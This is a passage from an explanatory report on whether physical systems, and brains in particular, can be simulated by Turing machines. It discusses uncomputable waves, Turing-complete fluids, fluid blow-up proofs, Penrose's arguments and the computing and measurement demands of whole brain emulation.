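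Physicists later found equations that avoid the theorem by slightly changing that condition. These equations left the phase of the particles' contribution undetermined for each arrangement of the force fields, and the phases have to be consistent with one another. Martin Lüscher solved this problem for the simplest kind of force, which includes electromagnetism. In *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (October 2026), Craig solved it for a class of theories that includes the Standard Model, by comparing the particles on a series of ever finer lattices. Craig worked out the proof with the AI model GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*.

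*A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (Witten, 2026) gives a related construction that answers the question of computability more directly. It keeps the force fields on the lattice, fills in their values between the points, and lets the particles move in continuous space. For a finite lattice, the calculation is an integral over finitely many variables, each with a limited range, and Witten shows that a computer could in principle evaluate every part of it. The unwanted particles do not return, because the calculation uses the squares of the troublesome operators and then recovers the signs that squaring removes.

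Both constructions still fall short of simulating the Standard Model. They restrict the force fields to vary little from one lattice point to the next. Physicists expect this restriction to stop mattering as the lattice spacing shrinks, but they have not proved it. Both constructions also use "Euclidean" time, which enters the equations like a fourth dimension of space. Calculating how a given starting state changes in ordinary time requires a further mathematical step that can greatly magnify errors.

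The calculation is also impractical. Lattice physicists usually sample field arrangements at random, in proportion to their weights, but in a chiral theory the weights are not all positive, so they cannot serve as probabilities. *Chiral Gauge Theory on a Computer* (2026) describes finding a formulation suited to numerical work as still an important problem. *Simulating a chiral gauge theory* (2026) reports the first simulation of its kind, of a much simpler chiral theory with one dimension of space.

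### Gravity

Nobody can yet say whether a Turing machine could simulate every process in which both gravity and quantum mechanics matter, because there is no settled quantum theory of gravity. Nielsen gives black hole evaporation as an example. Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects would also prevent computers from using black holes to run forever, but part of their argument again depends on swampland conjectures. They point out that each physical theory has its own version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, which may be true for one theory and false for another.

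Because of these gaps, the approximability thesis is not yet established for every physical system. The gaps matter less for brains, whose chemistry depends almost entirely on electrons, nuclei and electromagnetism, but they would matter much more if Roger Penrose were right that gravity makes quantum states in the brain collapse in a way that no Turing machine can simulate.

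## Proposed exceptions to approximability

A counterexample to the approximability thesis must be a physically possible system whose state after some finite time no single program can calculate to every desired accuracy. Mathematicians and physicists have found many systems with uncomputable or undecidable features, and people often cite these as evidence that computers cannot simulate nature. In some, a computable starting state leads to an uncomputable one. In others, questions about long-run behavior are undecidable, or the equations break down after a finite time. Some researchers have also proposed physics that would let a device or a brain compute things that no Turing machine can.

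### A wave with an uncomputable pressure

Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved in *The wave equation with computable initial data* (1981) that a wave can start in a computable state and later be in an uncomputable one. The equation is a standard one from textbooks:

u_tt = u_xx + u_yy + u_zz

For a sound wave, u is the amount by which the pressure at a point differs from normal, and the subscripts stand for second derivatives in time and in the three directions of space. In these units, the speed of sound is 1.

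A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose the air starts at rest and its starting pressure, u = f(r), depends only on the distance r from a centre. Sound from distance 1 reaches the centre from all directions at time 1. Solving the equation gives the pressure there at that time as f(1) + f′(1), where f′ is the rate at which the starting pressure changes with distance. A ripple that is too small to notice at the start can therefore have a large effect at the centre if it is steep enough.

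Now put all computer programs in a numbered list. If program n halts at step s, add this ripple to f in a shell around r = 1:

2^−(n+s) sin(2^s (r − 1))

A program that never halts adds nothing to f. The function is computable because programs that take a long time to halt contribute only tiny ripples. Running the first 50 programs for 50 steps each is enough to find f to within 10^−15. But the ripple for program n has a slope of exactly 2^−n at r = 1, however late the program halts. The pressure at the centre at time 1 is the sum of these slopes, so its nth binary digit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't. No Turing machine can compute that number, because computing its digits would solve the halting problem.

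If program 1 halts at step 100, for example, its ripple starts about 4 × 10^−31 units high and raises the pressure at the centre by 1/2. *Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* gives the general theorem. A linear law of a broad class turns every computable state into a computable one if and only if the law is bounded, meaning that it multiplies the size of a state (here, the greatest pressure anywhere) by at most some fixed factor. The wave equation is unbounded because it can multiply the size of a ripple by 2^s, and s has no limit.

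Later versions are stronger. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (2022) places the uncomputable value at the origin at time 2π. In *The Wave Equation with Computable Initial Data* (1997), Pour-El and Zhong constructed a wave that is uncomputable near every point of a region, so ignoring a single point does not avoid the problem.

The focusing is essential. Waves on a string move in only one dimension, so they cannot converge from all sides, and the formula for their later shape contains no slopes. *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) shows that some very smooth starting velocities, each easy to compute, lead to string positions that are computable but probably take more than polynomial time to compute.

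### Measuring slopes as well as pressures

The example depends on what it means for two starting waves to be close. If only their pressures have to be similar, no program can predict the pressure at the centre, because pressures that differ by less than 10^−30 at the start can differ by 1/2 later. As with the step function, no amount of precision in the input is enough.

Weihrauch and Zhong (1999), in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, proved that the difficulty disappears if the program also receives the slopes. One program can then compute the later pressures to any precision, given sufficiently precise starting pressures and slopes. They proved a similar result for Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two waves depends on their slopes as well as their values.

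Physicists have a reason to include slopes in the measure of closeness, apart from the answer it gives, because the energy of a wave depends on its slopes. The wave equation conserves energy, so if the difference between two waves has little energy at the start, it has little energy later. The ripple from program 1 was not small in energy, even at the start.

Under this measure, the starting wave in the example is uncomputable, because computing its slopes requires knowing which programs halt. This is consistent with the approximability thesis, because the program gets the answers to the halting problem from its input, as it did when simulating the neural networks with uncomputable weights.

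Could anyone use such a wave to compute something that a Turing machine cannot? Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, went through three ways of trying:

- Prepare the starting wave exactly. This would require getting infinitely many properties right, and measurements can guarantee only finitely many.
- Prepare a series of waves whose pressures come closer and closer to the right ones. The later waves need not settle down to anything, because of steep ripples too small to measure.
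- Match the slopes as well. The later waves then do approach the uncomputable one, but no program can list the slopes that the experimenter should aim for.

Weihrauch concluded that a wave computer was "very unlikely", but admitted that it was unclear how much argument is needed to show that an experiment is impossible. The message also reports Ning Zhong's proof that a program can compute the evolution of a single quantum particle, under a notion of computability closely related to measurement.

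Another reason to doubt the wave computer is that real air cannot carry ripples as short as it requires. If the unit of length is a metre, the ripple for a program that halts at step 100 has a wavelength of about 5 × 10^−30 metres, and air molecules are billions of billions of times larger than that. Pour-El and Richards's theorem is correct for an idealised medium, and it shows that one must define accuracy before asking whether a system is computable.

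### A tape in the digits of a coordinate

Other supposed exceptions concern the distant future. In 1990 the physicist Christopher Moore showed how a single moving point can act as a Turing machine whose tape is stored in the digits of the point's coordinates.

Two decimals, x and y, can represent a tape of 0s and 1s. The digits of x after the decimal point are the symbol under the head and everything to its right. The digits of y are the symbols to the left of the head, nearest first. For example, if the tape reads 0 1 0 1 1 and the head is on the middle 0, then x = 0.011 and y = 0.10.

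The small machine at the start of this report has a rule for state q2: on scanning a 0, write 1, move right and enter q1. After this step the tape reads 0 1 1 1 1 and the head is on the fourth symbol, so x = 0.11 and y = 0.110. Simple arithmetic gives the same result. For any rule that replaces symbol a with symbol b and moves right,

x → 10x − a

y → (y + b)/10

Moving left stretches y and squeezes x, the reverse of moving right. Each state of the machine is represented by its own square of points. The machine is then a rule for moving a point around a flat region, and it halts if the point enters the square for the halting state.

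Stretching a region tenfold in one direction and squeezing it tenfold in the other preserves its area. An incompressible fluid also preserves volume as it moves, so a fluid might be able to carry out these steps. In a ring-shaped channel with an imaginary disc across it, a speck of dust starts at some point on the disc, drifts around the ring and crosses the disc again somewhere else. With a suitable flow, each trip performs one step of the computation.

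Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas found flows of this kind for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (reviewed in González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, *Universality in Computable Dynamical Systems*, 2025). The flows are steady, so the velocity at each point never changes and only the speck's position records the computation.

In *Turing Complete Navier-Stokes Steady States via Cosymplectic Geometry*, Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025) found similar steady flows for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity, even though viscosity smooths out fine detail and might be expected to rule such flows out. They call a flow Turing complete if, for some universal machine, each question about whether the machine halts with a particular output corresponds to whether a particular path ever enters a particular region.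 No program can answer every such halting question, so no program can determine for every starting point where the speck will eventually go.

Their result has limited relevance to ordinary fluids. The fluid has to fill a specially curved three-dimensional space, and the required change to the space's geometry is generally not small. They also chose flows for which the viscous term in the equations is exactly zero, so viscosity has no effect on the flows or the computations they perform.

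Even in the idealised space, a program can follow the speck for any finite time. The flow is smooth and the space has a limited size, so the Lipschitz condition holds, and a program given the velocities to any precision can keep the error below any chosen limit. In Moore's scheme, each step requires about one more digit of the starting position. Only a question with no time limit, such as whether the speck will ever enter the region, is undecidable. *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* makes the same point about Turing machines built from colliding billiard balls. Their long-run behaviour can be uncomputable, but the paper calls this "routine" because the state at any given time is a computable function of the starting state.

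A real fluid could not store much of the tape either. In a flow one metre wide, the tenth decimal digit of a coordinate represents a distance about the size of an atom, and noise would scramble digits well before the tenth.

### The undecidable spectral gap

A similar result in quantum physics concerns a material's size instead of time. The spectral gap of a material, the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest, affects how it behaves near absolute zero. In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no program can determine, for every description of how neighbouring particles interact, whether a material has a gap.

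Cubitt and his colleagues considered a square grid of quantum particles, each of which interacts only with its neighbours. As the grid grows without limit, the two lowest energies stay at least a fixed distance apart in some cases, while in others the gap between them closes. They designed interactions that encode a Turing machine in the lowest-energy state, so whether there is a gap depends on whether the machine halts.

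For any finite grid, the Hamiltonian is a finite table of numbers. If each particle has d levels and the grid has L particles on a side, the table has d^(L²) rows, and a program can calculate the grid's two lowest energies to any precision. The calculation soon becomes impractical, but it always finishes. The undecidable question is about the limit of infinitely many particles. A grid might appear to have no gap up to some enormous size and then turn out to have one, and no computable formula gives a size large enough to settle the question. With such a formula, a program could calculate the gap at that size and solve the halting problem.

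Every actual sample of a material is finite, so its energies are computable if its interactions are. The undecidability of the spectral gap, like that of the Game of Life, counts against the super-bold thesis but not against the approximability thesis.

### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The mathematician Terence Tao wanted to use a computer made of fluid to show that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly reaches infinite speed in a finite time. Whether this can happen in three dimensions has been an open question for about 90 years. Tao (2014), in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, proved that blow-up occurs in a modified version of the equations that conserves energy in the same way as the originals. The proof suggested to him a way that blow-up might occur in the real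 equations.

Tao proposed building a machine out of moving fluid that would make a smaller, faster copy of itself and pass its energy to the copy, which would then do the same. If each generation took half as long as the one before, for example, infinitely many would fit into a finite time and the fluid's speed would grow without limit, which is called blow-up. As a step towards this, Tao showed that the Euler equations on suitably curved spaces can reproduce a large class of energy-conserving systems. The Turing-complete flows came out of this programme, but in 2025 González-Prieto and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet achieved blow-up in this way.

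The blow-up, when it came, did not use a computer made of fluid. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof by a system of AI agents, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, along with a version that a computer had checked. The equations are

u_t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure (per unit density), ν its viscosity and f any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the second equation means the fluid is incompressible. The theorem is that, for every positive viscosity, some smooth force drives the speed of a fluid initially at rest to infinity at time 1. The force stays within a bounded region and the fluid's kinetic energy stays finite.

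The flow is a vortex. Fluid spirals in towards an axis and speeds up as it does so, like a skater pulling in their arms, then flows out along the axis to make room for more. Let τ be the time left before the blow-up, and let h be a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Near the end, the vortex has these proportions:

| Quantity | Proportional to | Change when τ becomes a million times smaller |
|---|---|---|
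| Radius | τ^(1/2) | 1,000 times smaller |
| Height | τ^(1/2 − h) | Slightly less than 1,000 times smaller |
| Top speed | τ^(−1/2 − h) | Slightly more than 1,000 times greater |
| Kinetic energy of the core | τ^(1/2 − 3h) | More than 600 times smaller |

The last row follows from the others. Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, and the volume shrinks faster than the square of the speed grows. So the core's speed can grow without limit while the core has almost no energy.

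The hard part was keeping the force finite. One can always choose a flow first and define the force as whatever makes the equations balance, but for this vortex alone, that force would become infinite. OpenAI's proof adds small oscillating pulses in a ring around the core, which move momentum through the fluid so that the infinite part cancels.

A fluid under an outside force is not a closed system, so it was still an open question whether a fluid can blow up on its own. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof that it can, also with heavy use of AI and a computer-checked version. Tao (2026) describes their strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge and Buckmaster first calculated an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and then proved that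 an exact solution lies close to it. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* and a paper by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu each prove blow-up with no outside force for fluids without viscosity.

### Why blow-up is not uncomputability

None of these proofs shows that a fluid does something uncomputable. Before the blow-up, the flow is smooth and numerical methods can approximate it. At the blow-up, the equations stop giving a finite speed for the fluid, so there is no finite value for a program to approximate. Mathematicians can sometimes continue past this point with generalised solutions, but these may not be unique. OpenAI's paper cites a proof that two different generalised solutions can start from rest under the same force, if the force is not smooth at the start.

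A subtler problem is that for some differential equations, it is undecidable whether a solution will last until a given time, so no program can always tell in advance. A program computing the state at time 1 might then run forever, getting ever closer to an earlier time at which the solution blows up. But the undecidable question is again about the equations, and a real fluid still has a state at time 1 even if its equations don't give one.

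Real fluids cannot reach infinite speed, and the equations stop describing them well before that. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, although it is made of molecules, and as incompressible, although water does compress at high speeds. With water's viscosity of about 10^−6 square metres per second, and the unknown constant factors in the proof set to 1, the vortex would have a radius of about a nanometre, or a few water molecules, a trillionth of a second before the blow-up. Its speed would be about a kilometre per second, not far below the speed of sound in water. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that continuing from there would require tracking each particle individually. Whether a program can do that depends on the physics of molecules, and the results on quantum mechanics suggest that it can.

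### Computers that run forever near black holes

The proposals above describe ordinary matter with idealised equations. Others start from less familiar physics, in which a system might actually compute things a Turing machine cannot.

One proposed exception is the pair of computers in Copeland and colleagues' objection to Gandy. It requires a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, in which the first computer's entire endless run lies in the past of a single event elsewhere.

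Gábor Etesi and István Németi suggested in 2002 that a rotating black hole could provide such a spacetime. The standard solution for a rotating black hole has a second horizon inside the first. A traveller who falls towards the inner horizon reaches it in a finite time by their own watch, and on the way can receive signals from the entire future of the universe outside. The first computer stays outside and checks whether some program halts, while the traveller listens for its signal.

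Several things would have to go right:

- The outside computer must run forever without a fault. Some programs use more and more memory as they run, so it also needs unlimited matter and energy.
- The traveller has to survive the signals. Gravity raises the frequency of incoming light, and the increase grows exponentially with the time at which the light was sent, so a late signal arrives with enormous energy. The sender could use weaker signals, but stray starlight arrives with the same increase.
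- The inner horizon has to exist. Many physicists expect the incoming radiation to destroy that part of the black hole.
- The black hole has to last forever. According to Stephen Hawking's theory of black hole radiation, an isolated one with the mass of the Sun would evaporate in about 10^67 years.

The device can solve the halting problem only if the outside run is endless. With any fixed time limit, even 10^67 years, the traveller learns only whether a program halts within that time, which an ordinary Turing machine can also determine by running the program for the same number of steps. A device with an endless outside run would refute the approximability thesis if it could exist, but nobody has shown that the real universe contains a place where one could work.

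### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The physicist Roger Penrose proposed that the human brain is an exception. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that human mathematicians can do something no computer can, and that brains must therefore use uncomputable physics.

The argument starts from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and a program can check each derivation. For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true if and only if F cannot prove it. If F is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, then F cannot prove G, so G is true.

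Penrose's reasoning, in outline, is this:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all the methods by which mathematicians can establish truths of arithmetic.
2. Mathematicians trust their own methods, so they can see that F is consistent.
3. They can therefore see that G is true.
4. F cannot prove G, so F does not capture all their methods after all.

Most logicians and philosophers who have examined the argument reject it, usually at step 2. Gödel's theorem lets a mathematician prove that if F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. If F came from a simulation of a whole brain, it would be so complicated that nobody could be expected to recognise it as a description of their own reasoning, let alone check it for contradictions. Gödel himself concluded only that the human mind either surpasses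 every machine or can never solve some mathematical problems.

Trusting one's own methods is not good enough evidence that they are consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege published a system of axioms in 1893 that seemed sound to him, and Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it nine years later. Turing had already answered a version of the argument in 1950 by pointing out that nobody had proved human intellects are free of the limits that apply to machines.

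A program could still simulate a mathematician who really could see that G is true. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, not which sentences a program can print. A simulated brain would assert whatever the original asserts, including G and any mistakes. The argument also has to idealise mathematicians as having unlimited time, because a person states only finitely many theorems in a lifetime, and any finite list can be printed by some program.

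Penrose's proposal about physics is separate from the argument from Gödel, and could be true even if that argument fails. In ordinary quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of two positions until a measurement, when it is found in one of them. Penrose suggested that gravity causes this collapse without any measurement, after a time of about

t ≈ ħ / E

where E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two positions. Heavier objects collapse sooner. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that such collapses take place in microtubules, tiny tubes of protein inside neurons, and contribute to conscious thought.

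The formula gives the time of a collapse but not its outcome. If the outcome is random, a program with random bits can match its statistics, and the collapse is no exception to the thesis. Penrose needs the outcomes to follow a definite rule that no program can compute, but he has not stated one. Quantum combinations also may not last long enough in a warm brain. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that they would vanish within about 10^−13 seconds, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed the assumptions and estimated 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds, but even that would not show that the collapse is uncomputable.

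### Does undecidability rule out a simulated universe?

More recently, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) used incompleteness to argue, in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, that no algorithm could simulate the universe. They suppose that physicists will eventually express quantum gravity as a formal system with finitely many axioms, from which space and time can be derived. If the system is consistent and can express arithmetic, Gödel's theorem implies that some true sentences in its language cannot be proved within it.

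Faizal and colleagues infer that no algorithm can compute certain physical facts, such as the exact microscopic states of a black hole. They propose adding a "truth predicate", a non-algorithmic rule that picks out the true sentences, and they think this rule is realised in nature. Because a simulation has to run on an algorithm, they conclude that it would leave these truths out.

Their main evidence that nature contains such truths is a list of undecidable problems in physics, including the spectral gap and whether a system of many particles will settle into thermal equilibrium. These are general questions about infinite size or unlimited time, and a program can still calculate what happens in each finite case. The black hole example doesn't help either, because the approximability thesis lets a program receive the starting state as data, so the program doesn't have to derive the black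 hole's microscopic state from the axioms.

Faizal and colleagues also misapply a theorem by Gregory Chaitin. The complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Chaitin proved that each formal system has some number K such that the system can never prove that any particular string has a complexity greater than K. They take this to mean that every sentence with a complexity greater than K is undecidable. But if n is a long enough random number, the sentence "n = n" has a complexity greater than K, and any system with basic arithmetic can prove it in one line.

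Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, objects that proving things about a system is different from running it. A computer running the Game of Life can work out a pattern's next state without answering the undecidable questions about that pattern. To show that no program can simulate the universe, Faizal and his colleagues would have to find a physical process whose next state depends on the answer to an undecidable question.

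Part of the reply is circular. Redden writes that nobody has shown any proposed hypercomputer to be physically realisable "due to the Church-Turing thesis". But the 1936 thesis does not cover physical devices, and the dispute is about whether a physical version of it is true.

The Game of Life example is enough to support the objection without that sentence. The objection shows that unprovable truths alone give no reason to think the universe's next state is uncomputable. It does not show that the laws of physics are computable, because the Game of Life is computable by design and the universe might not be.

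## What simulating a particular brain would take

The approximability thesis implies that some program could simulate a brain to any precision. To simulate a particular brain, someone would need a fast enough computer, equations for how the brain's parts behave, values for every parameter in those equations, and the brain's starting state. The thesis assumes that the starting state is given. In Wolpert's version, the souped-up laptop can predict what a system will do only if someone has "fed it sufficient information" about the system's present state.

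Researchers who hope to supply all four call their goal whole brain emulation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) use "emulation" only for models that reproduce a brain's internal activity, at some chosen level of detail, as well as its outputs.

### Counting synapses

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. The simplest spiking model treats a neuron as a leaking membrane with two additions. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down, and when it crosses a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike and the voltage resets. Each neuron has thousands of synapses, so most of the work lies in updating those. With the highest synapse count, a thousand updates a second and one arithmetical operation per update, the program needs

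10^15 synapses × 10^3 updates × 1 operation = 10^18 operations per second

Ten operations per update, which is more realistic, would make it 10^19.

The fastest computer on the TOP500 list in November 2026 was LineShine, in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives its speed on the list's main test as 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second. It was more than 20% faster than the next machine when it first topped the list in June, according to TOP500 (2026). In theory, LineShine could run the less demanding version of the simulation faster than real time, and the more demanding one about five times slower.

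In practice it would be slower, because a brain simulation spends much of its time moving data between chips and memory. On a second test, which depends more on moving data, LineShine reached only 2.2 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, simulating a second of brain activity would take between 45 seconds and eight minutes. The program would also need 8 petabytes of memory, at 8 bytes per synapse, but El Capitan, the second-fastest machine, has about 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth between chips by a factor of 1.4.

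These are engineering problems, and they are large only for large brains. By the same survey's estimates, a single modern graphics processor could simulate a fly's brain, and a small cluster could simulate a mouse's.

### Counting atoms

If a brain of 1.4 kilograms were all water, it would contain about 1.4 × 10^26 atoms. Chemists who simulate molecules usually treat atoms as small balls that push and pull on one another. They move the balls forward about a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds) at a time, because atoms in a bond can complete a vibration in about ten femtoseconds. Allowing a thousand operations per atom per step,

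10^26 atoms × 10^15 steps × 10^3 operations = 10^44 operations per second

LineShine would take about a hundred million times the age of the universe to simulate the atoms in a brain for one second. Even that estimate assumes a method that needs less computation than an exact quantum calculation, which grows exponentially with the number of particles. Simulations of single ion channels, the proteins that let charge through a neuron's membrane, seldom cover more than a few microseconds, but a channel can take milliseconds or longer to open.

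Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made estimates of this kind in 2008, in a roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They considered eleven levels of detail, including these four:

| Level of detail | What the program tracks | Operations per second, as estimated in 2008 | Time LineShine would need for one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10^15 synapses | 10^18 | Half a second |
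| Electrical activity inside neurons | 10^15 short segments of neuron | 10^22 | 76 minutes |
| Proteins and other chemicals | 10^19 quantities | 10^26 | 17 months |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^43 | Ten million times the age of the universe |

The first estimate looks ten times too low, because the roadmap assumes ten operations per synapse but its total fits only one. The roadmap also underestimated prices. The more optimistic of its two forecasts was that a million dollars would buy 10^18 operations per second by 2019, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a supercomputer in that class at $600 million.

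### Which details matter

The computing requirements in the table differ by a factor of 10^25, and the approximability thesis gives no reason to choose one level over another. Only experiments can show how much of the detail affects what a person remembers or does.

Some evidence suggests that models that need little computation can reproduce much of a single neuron's behaviour. The classic detailed model, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley based on the giant nerve fibre of a squid, tracks the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane and takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond. In 2003 Eugene Izhikevich found a simplified model that reproduces at least as many kinds of firing with 13 operations. If other neurons respond only to the timing of spikes, the simplified model may be good enough. But the brain also contains hormones, supporting cells called glia, and hundreds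 of signalling molecules that act over seconds or hours, and nobody knows which of these a simulation could leave out. One estimate in the roadmap is 10^28 operations per second, assuming that microtubules, where Penrose and Hameroff proposed that quantum collapses occur, process information every nanosecond.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggested finding out how much detail is needed by simulating a small system as fully as possible, then simplifying the model until its behaviour noticeably changes. They would tolerate any deviation smaller than the brain's own variation between repeated trials, which is the within-the-noise standard. A recent benchmark, ZAPBench, sets a more modest test, in which a model sees ten seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 larval zebrafish neurons and has to predict the next thirty seconds.

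### A fly's brain from its wiring

As of autumn 2025, the largest brain with a complete and carefully checked wiring diagram was the adult fruit fly's, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the diagram to simulate about 127,400 of these neurons, with more than 50 million synapses. They used the simple spiking model for every neuron. The diagram showed which neurons connect and by how many synapses, and the researchers inferred whether each neuron excites or inhibits others from its predicted chemical transmitter.

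The only number left to choose was a scaling factor for the strength of every synapse in the brain, and everything else followed from the wiring. The researchers set this factor so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

They then activated or silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and antenna cleaning, 91% were right. One new prediction was that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

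This is strong evidence that wiring determines much of what these circuits do. But both behaviours depend on well-studied pathways from a sense organ to a muscle. Unlike many real neurons, the simulated ones are silent until stimulated. The model also omits the direct electrical connections between neurons (gap junctions) and treats dopamine and serotonin as simple excitation. It has no body, and it cannot learn because its synapses never change.

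Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took a different approach to the fly's visual system in the same year. They built a network of about 45,000 neurons from wiring diagrams of a small region that repeats across the eye, but left the connection strengths and response times of each cell type open. A computer then adjusted those numbers until the network could detect motion in film clips. They didn't train it to imitate recordings of real neurons, but its neurons developed known properties of the fly's, such as a preference for movement in one direction. The results depended strongly on having the right wiring and on correctly setting which synapses excite and which inhibit.

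Another group has since put this visual system into a simulated fly with a body, which used it to follow another fly. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues simulated a fly that walks and flies realistically, but they controlled it with an artificial network that learned by trial and error and by imitation and does not copy a real fly's wiring.

### Three hundred neurons

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. An ordinary home computer has enough computing power to simulate it, but the survey found no simulation that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour.

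OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls, but signals pass only from its neurons to its body. In BAAIWorm (2024), they pass both ways. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in great detail, with 14 kinds of ion channel, and five of these neurons were checked against electrical recordings. The synapses were then adjusted until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. The model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces none of its other behaviours.

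The main thing missing is measurements. Biologists have recorded the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's neurons, and recordings of activity cover about half of the neurons at once. The wiring also doesn't fully predict how signals travel. Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release molecules that reach other neurons without a synapse. No worm simulation in the survey includes these molecules.

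One could ignore the mechanism and learn to predict the worm's activity directly from recordings. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated that predicting two minutes of activity would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### From rat cortex to human scale

Researchers modeling mammalian brains have had to guess most of the wiring. The Blue Brain Project simulated 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses of rat cortex. A program filled a block of virtual tissue with realistic neurons, connected them where their branches came close together, and removed connections until the density matched measurements. Overall activity was similar to a real rat's, including the timing of the response to a moving whisker. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the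 connections in such a brain are realistic only statistically.

A model that matches a brain on one measure may not match it on another. The Allen Institute's model of mouse visual cortex, with about 230,000 neurons, was designed to fire at realistic rates. Three years later, another group found that the model's pattern of electrical currents did not agree with recordings, and had to adjust the connections. Quite different settings can also produce the same activity, so even a good match doesn't prove that the model's mechanism is right.

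The largest simulation in the survey, by Wenlian Lu and colleagues, has 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors and took between 65 and 119 seconds to simulate each second of activity. Lu and colleagues estimated the connections between regions from brain scans made up of 3-millimetre cubes, and adjusted the model to match scans of people looking at pictures. Across the cortex, the correlation between simulated and real scans was 0.75.

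This shows that computers can handle a model of this size. It is weak evidence that the model works like a brain, because Lu and colleagues had already fitted the model to the scans, and the scans average over huge numbers of neurons. No individual connection in the model corresponds to a particular connection in a real person's brain.

### Measuring a brain

To copy a particular person's brain, someone would have to map it. The standard method is to preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph them with an electron microscope. The largest piece of human brain mapped this way is about a cubic millimetre, and mapping it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain would produce more than a million times as much. At present speeds, scanning it within ten years would take about 30,000 microscopes.

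Tracing neurons through images of a brain can cost more than taking the images. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and paying people to correct the tracing would cost $7–21 billion. Software has improved quickly since then. Zanichelli and colleagues report that for pieces of brain of about a cubic millimetre, checking the tracing now costs roughly as much as imaging.

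A map of a brain's wiring does not directly give the strength of each synapse. In one part of the mouse cortex, larger synapses are reliably stronger, so strength can be estimated from size there. But a detailed model also needs to include each neuron's receptors and ion channels, and electron microscopy reveals little about which ones a neuron has.

The starting state is even harder to measure. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. In people, the best probes have followed about a hundred neurons at a time, during surgery. The problem may be less serious than it sounds, because surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and patients can wake with their memories intact. Long-term memories must therefore survive without ongoing activity, probably in lasting features such as the strengths of synapses. If so, a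 simulation could start from a plausible pattern of activity and still have the person's memories, though it would not continue the thought the person was having when the measurement began.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe and Smith think that no amount of effort will solve these problems. Their claim that nobody can obtain a brain's equations and starting state is part of a wider argument against artificial general intelligence, which goes roughly as follows:

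1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running an adequate mathematical model of it.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the whole human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Complex systems are non-ergodic, meaning that the average over one long history can differ from the average over all possible histories.
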